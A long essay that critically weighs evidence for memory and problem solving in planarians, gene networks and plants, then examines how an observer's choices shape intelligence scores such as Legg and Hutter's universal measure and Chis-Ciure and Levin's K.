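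Other treated pieces grew into normal-looking worms, and researchers assumed that the drug had failed to affect them. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They hypothesized that differences in voltage across the body act as a memory of the shape to regrow. If so, a worm with one head could still carry altered instructions for its next regeneration.

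Durant and colleagues kept worm trunk pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for three days after cutting and then let them regrow in spring water. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew two heads, 72% looked normal and about 3% had no eyes. They then cut the head and tail tip off 155 of the normal-looking worms and left them in plain water. This time 23% grew two heads, which untreated pieces of that size never do.

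The idea of a stored pattern deserves some credit for this discovery, because it gave the researchers a reason to cut up worms that others had counted as unaffected. But the number matters too. Here are three things octanol might have done to the normal-looking worms:

| What octanol did | Share that should grow two heads when cut again |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Stored an instruction to grow two heads | close to 100% |
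| Left each piece to grow one head or two by chance, at the original odds | about 25% |

The 23% result rules out the first possibility and fits the third much better than the second. Other results support the same conclusion. When Durant and colleagues gave normal-looking worms a second dose of octanol, 24.5% grew two heads, and neighboring pieces of one worm could turn out differently. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe the voltage pattern in these worms as a memory of how many heads to grow, but a worm that remembered two heads should not regrow one head three times out of four. Their description works better for worms that already had two heads, since all 100 grew two again.

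Durant and colleagues then looked for where the normal-looking worms stored the change. These worms matched untreated ones in their tissues, in the activity of several genes that mark heads and tails, and in where their stem cells were dividing. However, a voltage-sensitive dye showed that worms that later grew two heads had a region near the tail where the voltage resembled that of a head. Because the measurements focused on these worms, they don't show whether the dye could identify such worms in advance. The dye also measures voltage only in the outermost layers of cells.

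Changing the voltage was a better test. Durant and colleagues cut 102 two-headed worms and gave them a drug that makes the inside of cells more negative. About a third (34%) regrew with one head, and kept doing so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 control worms regrew two heads. Earlier experiments had shown that this drug can stop heads from forming, so a biologist with no interest in memory could have predicted that some worms would lose a head. It would have been harder to predict that the change would last, which follows from the idea of a rewritable memory.

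The idea of a switch also implies that a state can persist. A light switch stays where somebody left it, and an electrical circuit with two stable states can do the same. Durant and colleagues themselves call the voltage pattern a switch. They also quote the biologist T. H. Morgan, who suggested long ago that differences in electrical potential might explain why one end of a piece of an animal becomes the front and the other the back. Morgan added that animals with the wrong part at one end could be used to test this.

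The standard mechanistic account is based on genes in the Wnt pathway. *An insight into planarian regeneration* explains that switching off one of these genes, *β-catenin-1*, makes planarians grow heads at any wound. Durant and colleagues say that current Wnt models can't explain why two-headedness lasts through repeated cutting, why only some worms show it, or why a change in voltage can reverse it. This is a good argument for adding voltage to the models, but a weaker one for adding any kind of memory that a switch doesn't have.

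Two years later, Durant, Bischof and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Early Bioelectric Signals in the Regeneration of Planarian Anterior/Posterior Polarity*, studied what happens just after a cut. The gene *wnt1* becomes active at both ends of a trunk piece, so its activity can't distinguish them. The earliest known difference is in another gene, *notum*, which becomes active at the front wound about six hours after the cut. Durant and colleagues found that changing the voltage of the injured tissue during only the first three hours altered gene activity by the sixth hour and led to two-headed worms.

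The experiment supplies a mechanism that was missing from the mechanistic account, and the paper proposes a molecular model of how voltage affects the genes. A biologist who rejected all talk of cellular memory could have designed the experiment and welcomed its result. Researchers outside Levin's laboratory have also studied the question. *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms* (Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues, 2019) describes work at two universities in Aberdeen on the electrical cues that may determine whether stem cells form a head or a tail.

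### Flatworms that grow barium-tolerant heads

In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) kept planarians in barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes. According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, about 83% of the worms lost their heads within 72 hours. New tissue appeared after about 15 days, and by day 37 the worms had complete heads that tolerated the barium.

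Chis-Ciure and Levin treat the planarians' development of barium tolerance as problem solving. Planarians would rarely if ever have encountered barium as they evolved, so they presumably have no specific defense against it. Yet Emmons-Bell and colleagues found that only about 2,700 of the 138,026 gene sequences they examined (1.98%) changed their activity in the tolerant heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin infer that the cells searched efficiently through a vast number of possible combinations, and use the case to calculate a search-efficiency score.

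But a fixed response would also change only a few genes. When a room gets cold, a thermostat turns on one appliance out of the dozens in the house without first searching through the others. Planarians may never have encountered barium, but they have probably faced imbalances of charged particles and could have evolved a general response to them.

Nobody has watched the cells try some genes and reject others. According to the project's record at DDBJ, a Japanese archive of genetic data, Emmons-Bell and colleagues pooled RNA from 25 worms in each sample and collected the tolerant heads after 35 days, when the heads had already regrown. Their results therefore show gene expression in the regrown heads, but not how the cells arrived at it.

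The most specific predictions in this study came from a mechanistic model, and knowing only that planarians are good at solving problems would not have been enough to make them. The changes in gene activity suggested which channels were involved in the damage and which in the tolerance, and Emmons-Bell and colleagues tested this with drugs. Blocking calcium or chloride channels protected heads from their first exposure to barium. Blocking TRPM channels, which are more abundant in the tolerant heads, removed the tolerance.

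The tolerance also fades. After the worms spent 30 days in fresh water, a second exposure to barium destroyed their heads within 24 hours. People usually relearn how to solve a forgotten puzzle faster than they first learned it, so researchers could time the second regrowth to see whether the worms had kept anything from the first.

In July 2026, Levin's laboratory published a follow-up, *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) tested individual worms to learn whether each one finds its own solution and whether the presence of other worms helps. They sequenced RNA from 12 worms that had regrown their heads alone in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six worms that had recently regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

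Kapsetaki and colleagues expected the barium worms to differ from one another more than untreated worms do. The barium worms varied more than worms regrown from tails, but not significantly more than intact worms. Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar gene activity, and the other two formed a separate group. The researchers conclude that the worms don't each find one of many solutions, and they caution that two worms are too few to establish even a second solution. Only two gene transcripts consistently differed between worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30.

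We would expect these results if planarians have a built-in response. They don't rule out a search, because ten people who explore the same maze may all find the same exit. But if different solutions would have been evidence of problem solving, similar solutions should count at least a little against it. A defender who counts both as evidence for problem solving makes the attribution trivial.

Kapsetaki and colleagues also point out that the 2019 study didn't separate the effects of barium from the effects of growing a new head. Regrowth alone has a large effect: among untreated worms, 1,853 genes differed in activity between those regrown from tails and those that had stayed intact. Only 132 genes, out of 39,721, differed between the barium worms and the intact ones. We can't directly compare the 132 with the earlier figure of about 2,700, because the new study used whole worms and the old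 one used heads. The 2019 drug experiments don't have the problem of separating barium from regrowth, since they directly tested whether particular channels matter.

Barium is already a kind of obstacle test. It disrupts the potassium flow that a planarian normally relies on, yet most of the worms end up with a head. A harder test would be to keep the TRPM channels blocked as well for several weeks. If the worms grew barium-tolerant heads using other channels, they would be reaching the same end by yet another route, which is what William James meant by intelligence. If they never did, one fixed response would be the better explanation.

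### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

The protein that one gene makes can raise or lower the activity of other genes. Biologists describe these networks of genes with equations and simulate them on computers. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models* (2022), Biswas and colleagues asked whether such networks can learn as Pavlov's dogs did. The dogs at first drooled at food but not at a bell, but after hearing the bell with their food enough times, they drooled at the bell alone.

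To run the same experiment on a simulated network, a researcher chooses three genes to represent the food, the bell and the drooling. At first, activating the food gene must trigger the drooling gene, but activating the bell gene must not. The researcher activates the food and bell genes together for a while, then activates the bell gene alone. The network passes if the drooling gene responds.

Biswas and colleagues tried every possible choice of genes for the three roles. A network with n genes allows this many choices:

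n × (n − 1) × (n − 2)

A network of three genes allows six attempts, and a network of 20 allows 6,840. With thousands of attempts, any network might well pass at least once. Biswas and colleagues therefore tested 500 random networks as well as 35 models of real biological ones. The random networks serve the same purpose as the echo program in a safety test. If they passed as often as the biological ones, conditioning would be a common feature of equations like these, and we would learn little about living things from it.

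Chis-Ciure and Levin report that simulated gene networks can show several simple forms of learning. One is habituation, in which a response weakens as the stimulus is repeated. Another is conditioning, for which they cite a 2025 study by Pigozzi and colleagues.

A mechanistic account predicts all of this perfectly, because the simulation only follows the equations. Anyone who had fed in the same sequence of inputs would have seen the same outputs. But researchers used the comparison with dogs to decide which sequences to try. The resulting rule, "Activate these two together and later the second will be enough", is also much shorter than a set of equations, and someone can use it to control the network. For these simulations, saying that the network has learned an association therefore has predictive gain.

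Living cells may not do the same, because they contain thousands of genes that the models leave out. Researchers could test this by picking a pair of drugs that should work according to the simulation, giving them together to some cells and at separate times to others, and then giving both groups the second drug alone.

Levin may be right that nobody had tried to train these particular networks before, but the general idea that molecular networks can learn is older. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* (2008) pointed out that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation that a neural network can, so there is no reason only nervous systems should learn associations. *Stochasticity, Bistability and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2013) modeled associative learning in gene networks because their dynamics resemble those of neural networks. Both papers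 drew the idea from a comparison of mechanisms, without first assuming that cells have minds.

### Claims of learning that ran into trouble

Experiments on living cells have gone less well. Most biologists accept that single cells can habituate, but conditioning is much more controversial. The 2008 paper describes an experiment in which researchers gave the single-celled *Paramecium caudatum* electric shocks together with vibrations, until it reacted to the vibrations by trying to escape. This looks like conditioning, but repeated shocks might simply have made the cell more likely to flee from any disturbance. The 2008 paper notes that the experiment didn't rule this out, which would have required giving other cells the same shocks and vibrations at unrelated times.

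In 2021, Loy and colleagues reviewed a century of such work and, by Chis-Ciure and Levin's account, found that the evidence for associative learning in single-celled organisms has clear limitations and that at least some of the results don't replicate. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues were more hopeful in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (2021). They returned to Beatrice Gelber's mid-century experiments on conditioning in another species, *Paramecium aurelia*, and argued that the old criticisms of her findings are open to reinterpretation. Their argument is a reason to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't confirm her findings without new results.

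The best-known claim about plants comes from *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016), which describes an experiment with garden peas in Y-shaped mazes. Peas grow toward light, so light took the place of the food in Pavlov's experiment with dogs, and wind from a fan took the place of the bell. For three days, the fan always came on before the light, in the same arm of the maze for some plants and in the opposite arm for others. The plants were then tested with the fan alone. It influenced which arm the trained plants grew into but had no effect on untrained ones.

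The test was well chosen because the rival accounts predict different results. If peas can't form associations, training should not change how they respond to wind. Using both arrangements also helps, because a plant that had only become attracted to wind would grow toward the fan in both, while one that had learned where the light would be should grow away from the fan if the light had been in the opposite arm during training.

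Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more plants and did not find the effect. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), Gagliano and colleagues replied that Markel's version was unsuitable for testing associative learning. Markel compared the two set-ups in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'* (2020) and argued that the differences between them could not explain the failure to replicate. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites Adelman's review of earlier research on associative learning in plants. Adelman found both positive and negative results, but nobody had replicated any of the positive ones.

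How much Markel's failure should change our minds depends on how good the replication was. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that peas can or can't learn this way. Suppose also that a sound replication would find the effect 80% of the time if it is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. After a failure, the probability that peas can learn this way falls from 50% to:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.95) = 17%

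If Gagliano and colleagues are partly right, and Markel's set-up would have detected a real effect only 40% of the time, the probability falls to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or 39%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that criticizing a replication can weaken its result without making it worthless.

The pea experiment is a problem for proponents of plant learning, but it helps answer the worry that attributions of intelligence exclude nothing. Gagliano and colleagues' claim implied that trained peas would not ignore the fan, and in Markel's experiment they seem to have ignored it. If attributions of learning were trivial, Markel would have had nothing to replicate.

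An experiment can refute an attribution of intelligence only if the attribution is tied to a procedure and a result. Markel's experiment, for example, can't refute the claim that peas would learn under some other training. Chis-Ciure and Levin welcome Loy and colleagues' criticism as a correction, but they also repeat Levin's remark about an IQ test for the observer, which could be used to excuse any failure.

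In many disputes about plants, unlike this one, nobody doubts the results. When an insect wounds the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a chemical signal sets off waves of calcium that travel to distant leaves and start their defenses. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution* (2026) notes that there is no real controversy about this, only about whether to call it cognition. Repeating the experiment won't settle that question. Anyone who calls it cognition needs to say what else the plant should be able to do if they are right.

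### What the successful experiments support

A biologist can test all of these hypotheses without believing that cells have minds. Levin agrees that people can explore the biology without accepting "minds everywhere". So confirming one of the hypotheses doesn't confirm his wider view, just as refuting the claim about peas doesn't refute it.

The evidence is strongest for memory in flatworms. A brief drug treatment changes what a worm will regrow long afterward, the change doesn't show in the intact body, and altering the voltage can reverse it. Anyone who denies that the worm stores something has to explain these results. But "memory" here may mean only that a past event left a lasting, reversible trace that affects later growth. A magnet can also hold a lasting, reversible trace of a past event. The experiments don't show that the worm's trace represents a body with two heads, which Adams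 would require, and the worms that usually regrow one head are evidence against the simplest version of that idea.

The barium experiments are much weaker evidence of problem solving. They show that planarians can recover from a poison they are unlikely to have evolved to handle, which is impressive however they do it. "Search" is one explanation, but the idea for the drug tests came from a model of ion channels, and the 2026 study found less variety than Kapsetaki and colleagues had expected.

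The framework deserves credit for suggesting experiments, since a way of thinking that regularly leads to good ones is valuable even if it is false. Judging how valuable requires counting its failures as well as its successes, because a laboratory that tries a hundred unusual ideas will probably get a few striking results. Biologists who think only about genes and chemicals also make discoveries, such as the effect of *β-catenin-1* on planarian heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin's standard is whether the framework does better than conventional approaches, and a list of its successes alone can't show that.

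The comparison could be made fairer by having each side predict the result of an experiment before anyone knows it. *Collective intelligence* (2024) suggests a good candidate: replacing half of a planarian's stem cells with those of another species whose head has a different shape, then cutting off the head. The new head might match one species, fall somewhere in between, or keep changing as each species' cells remodel it toward their own usual shape. According to the review, no existing model predicts which of these will happen.

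The review calls the outcome a collective decision about head shape, but that description fits all three possibilities. A stronger claim would be that each group of cells keeps working toward its own species' shape, in which case the head should never settle into a stable shape. If the head quickly settled into an in-between shape, that claim would be wrong, and a model in which cells simply respond to a blend of chemical signals would be more plausible.

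## How much of an intelligence score comes from the observer's choices

Some researchers want to replace vague claims about a system's intelligence with a number. But somebody has to make choices before calculating that number, and the result may depend more on those choices than on the system. One way to check is to change a single choice and recalculate the number for the same system.

### Averaging over every possible environment

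The most ambitious score comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer could simulate, provided its total reward never exceeds 1, and add up how well the agent does:

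Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and L(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. An IQ test might ask what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

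Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter can still argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer, ranks below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them, because Deep Blue can only play chess. They rank AIXI highest. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward across all these environments, and no computer could run it.

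These rankings seem sensible. Legg and Hutter call their measure objective, but they concede that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language used to measure L.

### Changing the language

A program that translates between two languages limits how much an environment's shortest descriptions in those languages can differ in length. But each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a small difference in length changes the weight a lot. If one agent succeeds only in environment A, another only in environment B, and each environment takes 20 bits to describe, the agents tie. In a language that describes A in 15 bits and B in 25, the first agent scores 1,024 times as much as the second.

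Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be as large as the score allows. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action ends all reward forever, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. They choose a language that describes this environment so briefly that the environment gets, say, 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The construction depends only on AIXI's first action, so it works against any agent.

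A language can also favor a particular agent, such as the thermostat stuck at 20 degrees. An environment could give rewards normally until the agent sets the room to any other temperature, then stop them for good. If the language gives that environment nearly all the weight, hardly any agent can score higher than the stuck thermostat. Leike and Hutter's own example is an agent that does nothing.

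The choice of language matters much less in pure prediction, where it adds only a fixed number of mistakes. A forecaster who wrongly expects rain still finds out that the day was dry. By contrast, an agent in many of Legg and Hutter's environments cannot recover from a single wrong move.

Legg and Hutter expected that switching between *simple* languages would matter little, at least for highly intelligent agents. This requires a criterion for which languages are simple or natural, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found one. If a language counts as simple when it has a short translator to some standard language, the observer must still choose the standard. Even a language with a short translator can distort scores a lot. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a language that makes every ordinary program ten bits longer can cut the weight of ordinary environments to about a thousandth.

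The proof relies on contrived languages, and it doesn't show that two languages in everyday use would give different results for Deep Blue. It does show that the formula doesn't rule out contrived languages, so the observer has to. The choice of language matters less for some questions. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo, in which people continue sequences such as a, d, g, j. It uses only questions where one answer fits a much simpler pattern than its rivals do, so the next letter should be m under most languages.

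### Counting what a rule allows

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on the length of programs. Bennett objects to scoring software by itself, because a program does nothing until hardware runs it, and different hardware can make the same program behave differently. Bennett therefore treats the program, its body and its surroundings as one system, and measures how well that system generalizes from a few examples.

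Suppose an apprentice watches a plumber do three repairs. Each time, the plumber wears blue overalls and turns off the water first. "Turn off the water first" fits all three repairs, and so does "turn off the water first and wear blue overalls". The first rule allows more ways of doing a repair, so Bennett calls it *weaker*. Bennett argues that the weakest rule that fits the examples is the most likely to work on new tasks. *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) summarizes experiments with binary arithmetic in which choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalization by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest.

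To count what a rule allows, someone has to specify a vocabulary, the set of facts that the system can tell apart. If the vocabulary has one word each for red, blue and green, "anything but red" and "anything but blue" both allow two colors. If it instead has ten words for shades of red, "anything but red" still allows two, but "anything but blue" allows eleven. Bennett can reply that an animal's eyes determine which colors it can distinguish, so the observer doesn't choose the vocabulary.

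The other assumptions are harder to attribute to the animal. Bennett treats every task in the vocabulary as equally likely, arguing that otherwise the environment would have favored some goals over others. But squirrels face problems about nuts much more often than problems about chess. Bennett also takes the correct outputs for each task as given, and calls that choice arbitrary. The theoretical upper limit on intelligence requires an unrestricted vocabulary, and Bennett accepts that no system we can build will have one.

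The 2025 paper offers a comparison that needs no weights. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. By this standard, a smartphone is more adaptable than a pocket calculator at office work. But the comparison needs a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment will reward one choice forever and punish the other.

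### How much faster than chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid averaging over environments by scoring a system on one task at a time. They compare how long the system takes to reach a goal with how long a random searcher would take:

K = log₁₀ (random searcher's cost / system's cost)

The null model is a random searcher. A system that does no better than the random searcher scores 0, one ten times faster scores 1, and one a hundred times faster scores 2. The score can be based on energy or any other resource the system uses, but both worked examples use time.

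In the first example, an amoeba follows a chemical to food 100 micrometers away, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that this takes roughly 100 seconds. For the random searcher, they divide the square of the distance by a measured rate of random crawling, which gives 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so K is about 2.2. They also try another common formula for random movement, which lowers K to between 1.9 and 2.0.

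The 100 seconds may also be too short. The paper describes the amoeba as pushing out a 3-micrometer extension about every 15 seconds. If each extension moved the cell forward by that distance, the trip would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5. The amoeba would still be at least 30 times faster than chance.

The second example is the flatworms that regrew barium-tolerant heads. About 2,700 gene sequences changed activity in those heads, and Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose the worm had to find the right ten. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. At that rate, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so K is about 21.

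They call this a very conservative estimate, but no experiment has shown that the worm needs ten changes. Only the first row below is Chis-Ciure and Levin's. The others repeat their calculation with one number changed:

| Genes the worm must change | Genes to choose from | K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,700 | about 21 |
| 3 | 2,700 | about 3 |
| 2 | 2,700 | about 0.1 |
| 1 | 2,700 | about −1.5 |
| 10 | 138,026 | about 38 |

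If two changes are enough, the worm does barely better than chance. If one is enough, the random searcher finishes in its first 30-hour round and easily beats the worm. In the last row, the searcher can choose from all the sequences the original study examined, and the result shows that using only 2,700 was cautious. Assuming that ten changes are needed was not cautious, and that assumption accounts for nearly all of the score.

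The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If a million combinations would protect the worm, K falls by 6, to about 15.

### A sinking bead

Nothing in the formula requires the system to be alive. Consider a silica bead with a radius of one micrometer, sinking through one millimeter of still water. This example isn't in the paper, but we can score it in the same way as the amoeba. If silica is about twice as dense as water, the standard formula for slow sinking (Stokes's law) gives a speed of about 2.2 micrometers per second, so the bead reaches the bottom in about 460 seconds. For the random searcher, we can use a bead that only drifts as water molecules knock it about. Its diffusion rate is about 0.22 square micrometers per second, and dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days:

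K = log₁₀ (4,600,000 / 460) = 4

The bead scores higher than the amoeba partly because it travels ten times as far, and a steady mover's advantage over a random one grows with distance. Over the amoeba's 100 micrometers, the bead still scores about 3. A bead ten times as wide would score about 7 over the full millimeter, because it sinks faster and drifts more slowly.

Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that K is only as good as its null model, and that the random searcher must face the same physical constraints and costs as the system. Gravity acts on every bead in the water. If we include it in the null model, the random bead sinks too, and K is 0.

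That seems right for the bead, but the amoeba's receptors and the proteins that move it are also physical. If we gave those to the random searcher, it would follow the chemical as well, and the amoeba would score 0. The observer has to decide which parts of the physics belong to the task and which belong to the system's way of solving it. Requiring a system to move using its own energy would exclude the bead, which gravity pulls, and keep the amoeba. But it would also keep a wind-up car, which, if someone points it at a wall, will get there much sooner than a car that turns at random.

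Chis-Ciure and Levin also say that researchers must declare all these choices. In their example, a patch of brain has 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random search could run through possible connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of individual spikes, and each option would give a different K. Declaring the choice lets critics redo the calculation, as with the ten genes, but doesn't establish which choice is right.

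### Putting something in the way

Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of intelligence excludes the bead more directly. Following William James's idea of a fixed goal and variable means, they define intelligence as searching effectively for a goal "despite unforeseen obstacles". But the formula for K doesn't require obstacles, so a system can get a high K without facing any.

*Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization* (2026) judges a system's competence by how well it reaches a goal from diverse starting positions. Varying the starting position isn't enough to exclude the bead, because the bead reaches the bottom from anywhere in the water.

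An obstacle test works better. If we put a small shelf with a raised rim under the bead, the bead lands on the shelf and stays there, because it would have to go up before it could reach the bottom. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes the general point that a system merely rolling down a physical gradient would fail at a novel barrier. We could include the test in K by timing both searchers with the shelf in place. A bead that only drifts would eventually wander around the shelf, but the sinking bead would stay on it, so the sinking bead's K would be far below zero.

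Testing the amoeba requires a more carefully designed obstacle. If we put a solid wall in its path, the chemical will spread around the edges, and the amoeba can get past the wall by following it. A fine mesh that lets the chemical through but blocks the cell would be a harder test. Following the chemical would take the amoeba straight into the mesh, so it would have to turn away from the strongest signal to get around, like a dog walking away from its food to get past a fence. We can't tell from a K of 2.2 whether the amoeba would do this.

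Passing an obstacle test isn't proof of intelligence either. A stream blocked by a log rises until it flows over or around the log. We can predict this without assuming the stream has a goal, just as well, from the rule that water runs to the lowest point it can reach.

### Comparisons that survive a change of null model

When two systems face the same task, the random searcher's time cancels out of the comparison. If one strain of amoeba reaches the food in 100 seconds and another takes 400, their K values differ by 0.6 whichever null model we use for both. This comparison is robust, but it requires only the two measured times.

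Comparisons across different tasks are much less secure. With ten genes, the worm scores about 19 points more than the amoeba. With three it is slightly ahead, and with two it falls behind. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to put amoebas, flatworms and brains on the same scale, but even the order of the first two depends on this gene count, which nobody has measured.

Whether a system beats chance at all can depend less on the observer's choices than its exact score does. The amoeba would lose its advantage only if the estimate for random crawling were about 150 times too high, or about 30 times too high if the trip takes 500 seconds. The worm's advantage is easier to overturn, even if it does need ten genes. If each useful change helps a little by itself, and the cells can keep it and pass it on, the 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 genes in one 30-hour round and keep one that helps. Ten rounds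 would find all ten in under two weeks, so simple trial and error would be faster than the worm. Real genes may not work so independently.

A random search is usually the easiest baseline to beat. When Orseau and colleagues' method compares an agent with random motion, even a dot that always moves right can look strongly goal-directed. Researchers can guard against this by adding a more capable baseline. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) does so for programs that search for paths between related theories in physics. It compares the number of possibilities a program explores with the numbers for two other searches, one that uses no information about the problem and one that uses some knowledge of the physics. A program that beats only the first may just be using facts that any physicist would have built in. For the flatworm, a good second baseline would be a fixed response to disturbed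 levels of charged particles, but Chis-Ciure and Levin don't estimate how long that would take to produce a barium-tolerant head.
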